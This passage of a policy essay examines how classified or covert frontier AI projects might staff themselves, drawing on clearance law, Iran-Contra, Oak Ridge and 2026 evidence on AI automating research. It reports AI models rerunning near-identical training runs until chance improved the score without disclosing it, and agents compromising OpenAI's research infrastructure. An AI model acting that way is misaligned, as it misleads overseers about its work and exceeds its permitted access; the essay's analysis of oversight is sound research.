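So graded access could work very well for a company that secures its weights and accepts that ideas will sometimes leak, but quite badly for one that tries to keep all its research secret, as a classified frontier project probably would. Companies could improve these estimates by publishing the share of technical jobs they would place at each Sensitivity Level, which would reveal nothing about individual employees.

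Even the favourable cases depend on people being able to change jobs without losing much of their value. An engineer who builds internal tools can often build different ones. But if all the important cryptography at a company has become secret, a foreign cryptographer there would keep a salary and have to find another subject.

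## Covert projects, and whether AI can replace excluded staff

Clearances and graded access work only if the employer can tell someone in authority what it is doing. A covert project can't, so it would have to find staff another way. It would also gain more than a classified project would from AI that could do the work of people it couldn't hire.

### Classified and covert projects as employers

A classified project loses some recruits to vetting, but vetting also lets it hire strangers, because the state's investigators and adjudicators check them. Anyone denied clearance can usually appeal.

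The government also has to tell Congress that the project exists. Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year to the congressional defence committees on the department's special access programs, describing each one and giving its cost. The department may not start a new program until 30 days after it has notified the committees. Similar rules cover the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons work.

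The Secretary can waive these requirements case by case if following them would harm national security. The Secretary then gives the information, and the reason for the waiver, only to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. A separate law requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit notice of a covert action, as the law defines it, to a few congressional leaders. These exceptions can reduce the number of legislators who know to a handful, but not to zero. A researcher who thinks a waived program is breaking the law can therefore still complain to someone in Congress who knows the program exists.

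A covert project has none of this. Its organisers could rely on people they already trust, or employ people who do not know the project's real purpose.

Relying on trusted people would leave a very small pool. The citizenship rule and the bar on drug users apply to clearances, so a covert project could in principle employ a Canadian or a cannabis user whom a classified project would have to reject. But the organisers would know few specialists well enough to trust them, and every approach to someone new would risk exposure. If each person approached had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance that nobody had reported it would be 82 per cent after ten approaches, 36 per cent after 50 and less than 2 per cent after 200. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and organisers would presumably start with their closest allies. But even at 0.5 per cent, the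 chance that nobody had reported the project after 200 approaches would be only 37 per cent.

The people chosen this way would probably also be alike. The organisers would test them for personal loyalty, with no written criteria and no appeal.

The Iran-Contra affair shows what a group like this can do. In the mid-1980s Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, helped to arm Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had cut off military aid to them, and officials hid this from the oversight committees. North relied on a retired Air Force general, Richard Secord, who brought in a business partner and experienced aircrews. The operation collapsed in late 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its aircraft and captured a crew member. North mostly needed logistics skills, which retired officers had. The organisers of a covert AI project would be unlikely to have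 enough trusted friends who could train a frontier model.

| Staffing method | Size of pool | Variety of people | Could an objector tell that something was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified project, normal vetting | Large, but mostly citizens | Narrowed by foreign ties and perhaps by politics | Often, within their own compartment |
| Covert project, trusted people | Very small | Very narrow | Yes, but the organisers chose people unlikely to object |
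| Covert project, unwitting staff | Up to that of an ordinary company | As wide as the company's | Only if they worked out the purpose |

Using unwitting staff would solve most of a covert project's recruitment problem, if people could do the work without knowing what it was for.

### What the workers at Oak Ridge knew

At Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium site in Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked without knowing what they were making. Most found out from the news of Hiroshima in August 1945. Many of the operators who ran the machines separating uranium-235 were young women just out of high school, who turned knobs to keep needles in the right range. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the site, recalled that the operators outproduced a team of scientists in a contest because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

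Oak Ridge was classified rather than covert, because the President had authorised it and officials told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944. It shows that a project can keep a large workforce ignorant of its purpose, at least when the work consists of following instructions.

Ignorance was dangerous in other jobs at the site. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a visiting colleague found workers handling uranium solutions who didn't know that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger.

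Feynman also described a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punch-card machines at Los Alamos. At first nobody told them what the numbers were for, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Some of the gain came from a new way of running several problems at once, but he said that the soldiers began inventing better methods themselves once they understood the work.

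AI research is much more like the punch-card room than the control panels. Researchers choose each experiment by interpreting the last one, and they can hardly do that without knowing that they are building a powerful model, which they also use every day.

Staff might not know who will control the finished system, or whether the person who approved the work had the authority to do so. A model that writes good code looks much the same whether a hospital or a secret police force will run it, so people who work on its general abilities could go a long time without learning its intended use. Those who train it to behave in a particular way would find out sooner, because they see examples of what it is supposed to do. Oversight depends most on the few employees who have a chance to notice a misuse, since the rest of an AI company's staff could contribute to it unknowingly.

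### The research AI now does

If AI could do the work of excluded staff, a covert project might manage with only its trusted people, and a classified one could do without many of its researchers. AI 2027 assumes something close to this when it treats dismissals as a minor loss. The evidence from late 2026 supports part of the claim.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.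 The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included details of bottlenecks, which would best show where people are hardest to replace.

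OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. The figure for March was 23 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to users. A project would still need people to find out which tasks the agents got wrong, so it could not dismiss 46 per cent of its staff on the basis of these figures. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

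OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) shows how its researchers divide work with agents. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents had taken over so much troubleshooting that one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers with failed experiments. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

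### The judgement that still rests with people

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could do a whole research project by itself (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to each invent a better way of refining a trained model, with 3,000 hours of GPU time apiece and no internet access. It compared their methods with one that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

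Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. It apparently did so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol's write-up did not mention this. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all the AI's research carefully.

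Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, but neither fully matched its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several experiments went badly. This suggests that the models have trouble carrying out ideas, not only coming up with them. The test covered a single invention, and AI labs have released stronger models since. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

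AI now does much of the coding, monitoring and repair in AI research. People still choose what to investigate and judge whether a result is real. They also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to OpenAI's September post. A laboratory needs far fewer people to make these decisions than to write its code, but they have to make them well, and they may be the hardest staff to replace if they cannot get clearances.

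### Whether AI multiplies people or replaces them

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much AI helps. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, a project left with 720 of them could use that help to move about 20 per cent faster than the full laboratory without AI. A project left with 380 would move at about 63 per cent of the full laboratory's speed without AI. Both figures assume that speed is proportional to the number of researchers.

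But a rival could use AI too. If AI multiplies each researcher's output, a project that loses 28 per cent of its researchers is still 28 per cent slower than one that kept them all and has the same AI. AI narrows that gap only if it can do the missing researchers' work.

Suppose an agent's workday is worth half a person's, and agents keep working as before when people leave. At OpenAI's August ratio, agents add the equivalent of about one and a half human workdays for each day a person works. Losing 28 per cent of the researchers would then reduce total labour by 11 per cent, and losing 62 per cent would reduce it by 24 per cent. These estimates are probably too optimistic for 2026, since researchers direct the agents and frequently have to rescue them.

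The limit could also be tighter than either calculation suggests. Thomas Kwa considers what happens if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, in an analysis that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with. In that case, if the other work initially took half of researchers' time, faster coding could at most double output. A project that had also lost some of the people who do the other work could not reach double its original output.

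### Fewer people to clear, and more depending on each

If automation improved until a project needed 100 people instead of 1,000, strict vetting would limit it much less. Even under the high assumptions, 380 of the original researchers could get clearances, nearly four for every post. The project could add a polygraph that wrongly failed 16 per cent of them and still have about 319. Investigators could process 100 cases sooner than 1,000, and personal waivers, which did little for staff numbers in the wartime projects, could cover a sizeable share of the team.

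Those numbers help only if the candidates are interchangeable, and a team that small would probably depend on rare skills. Each remaining person would also know more of the project's secrets, so a single spy could do more damage.

An objector would also matter more. Suppose 2 per cent of researchers would report a serious abuse or refuse to take part in it, and that vetting might reduce this to 1 per cent. The table shows the chance that a project has at least one such person, if they are spread at random.

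| People in a position to notice | 2% would object | 1% would object |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 20 | 33% | 18% |

If vetting removed half of the potential objectors from a project of 1,000 people, several would almost certainly remain. A project of 20 would probably have none even without vetting, and removing half of the potential objectors would nearly halve the chance of having at least one. Vetting's effect on dissent therefore matters more as projects shrink, even if vetting is no more biased than before. Smaller size also helps covert projects, because organisers who needed 20 people instead of 200 would have to make far fewer risky approaches to potential recruits.

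A lone objector could have more power in a small team than in a large one. If she is the only person who can judge whether a training run has gone wrong, her refusal might stop the work. She would lose that power once AI could make the judgement instead. An AI model might also refuse an improper order, but the people giving the order may control its training.

Automation may also create jobs for trustworthy people, because a project would need people it trusted to watch its agents. The number of people it had to clear might therefore fall by less than the number it employed. A project that had replaced excluded staff with agents would also lose much of its workforce if it had to pause them. OpenAI shut down part of its training system in July after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks.

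### Proposed safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, drew on interviews with experts to propose protections for a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Several of them concern staff who disagree with their managers:

- A dissent channel would have to resolve technical disagreements, not merely record them. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, a panel of three reviews each case, ideally people outside the objector's chain of command, and a surrogate can speak for the objector to keep them anonymous.
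- Contractors could use the channel as well as government employees.
- The law would protect people who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. They would not have to prove a "substantial and specific danger".
- Any member of staff could halt a training run for a short time, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

The second and third would close gaps in current whistleblower law, which does not clearly protect people who use dissent channels. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a team of 20, where everyone knows each other's concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause, and suggests that staff could instead ask a monitoring team to order the pause. A nervous security officer might treat staff's power to pause as a reason for tougher vetting, which could remove the people most likely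 to use it properly.

Another proposal would enlarge the talent pool. A team developing ways to verify international AI agreements could work outside the core project, with looser clearance requirements and possibly foreign partners. This would give some excluded researchers useful work, though not on the frontier model.

Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research, because a thirtyfold acceleration could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. Under such a limit, a project could use AI to replace only a limited number of lost staff. All of these protections require leaders to accept oversight, so they would not protect the staff of a covert project.

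### Measuring what one missing person costs

Benchmarks do not show how much a project loses when a researcher leaves, and they may become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A company could measure the loss directly by pairing similar research projects and moving one senior researcher off a randomly chosen project in each pair for two months. Half of the pairs would have unlimited use of AI agents, and the other half only the tools of a year earlier. An outside evaluator such as METR would then judge each project's progress without knowing which ones had lost someone.

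If losing the researcher set projects back by 20 per cent with the old tools and 5 per cent with agents, AI would be replacing people. If the setback were 20 per cent in both cases, AI would only be making people more productive, and excluding staff would slow projects as much as before. A bigger setback with agents would mean that automation had made the remaining people more important. The company should run the test separately for coders, research leaders and safety staff, since the results are likely to differ, and repeat it every few months while the models are changing this fast.
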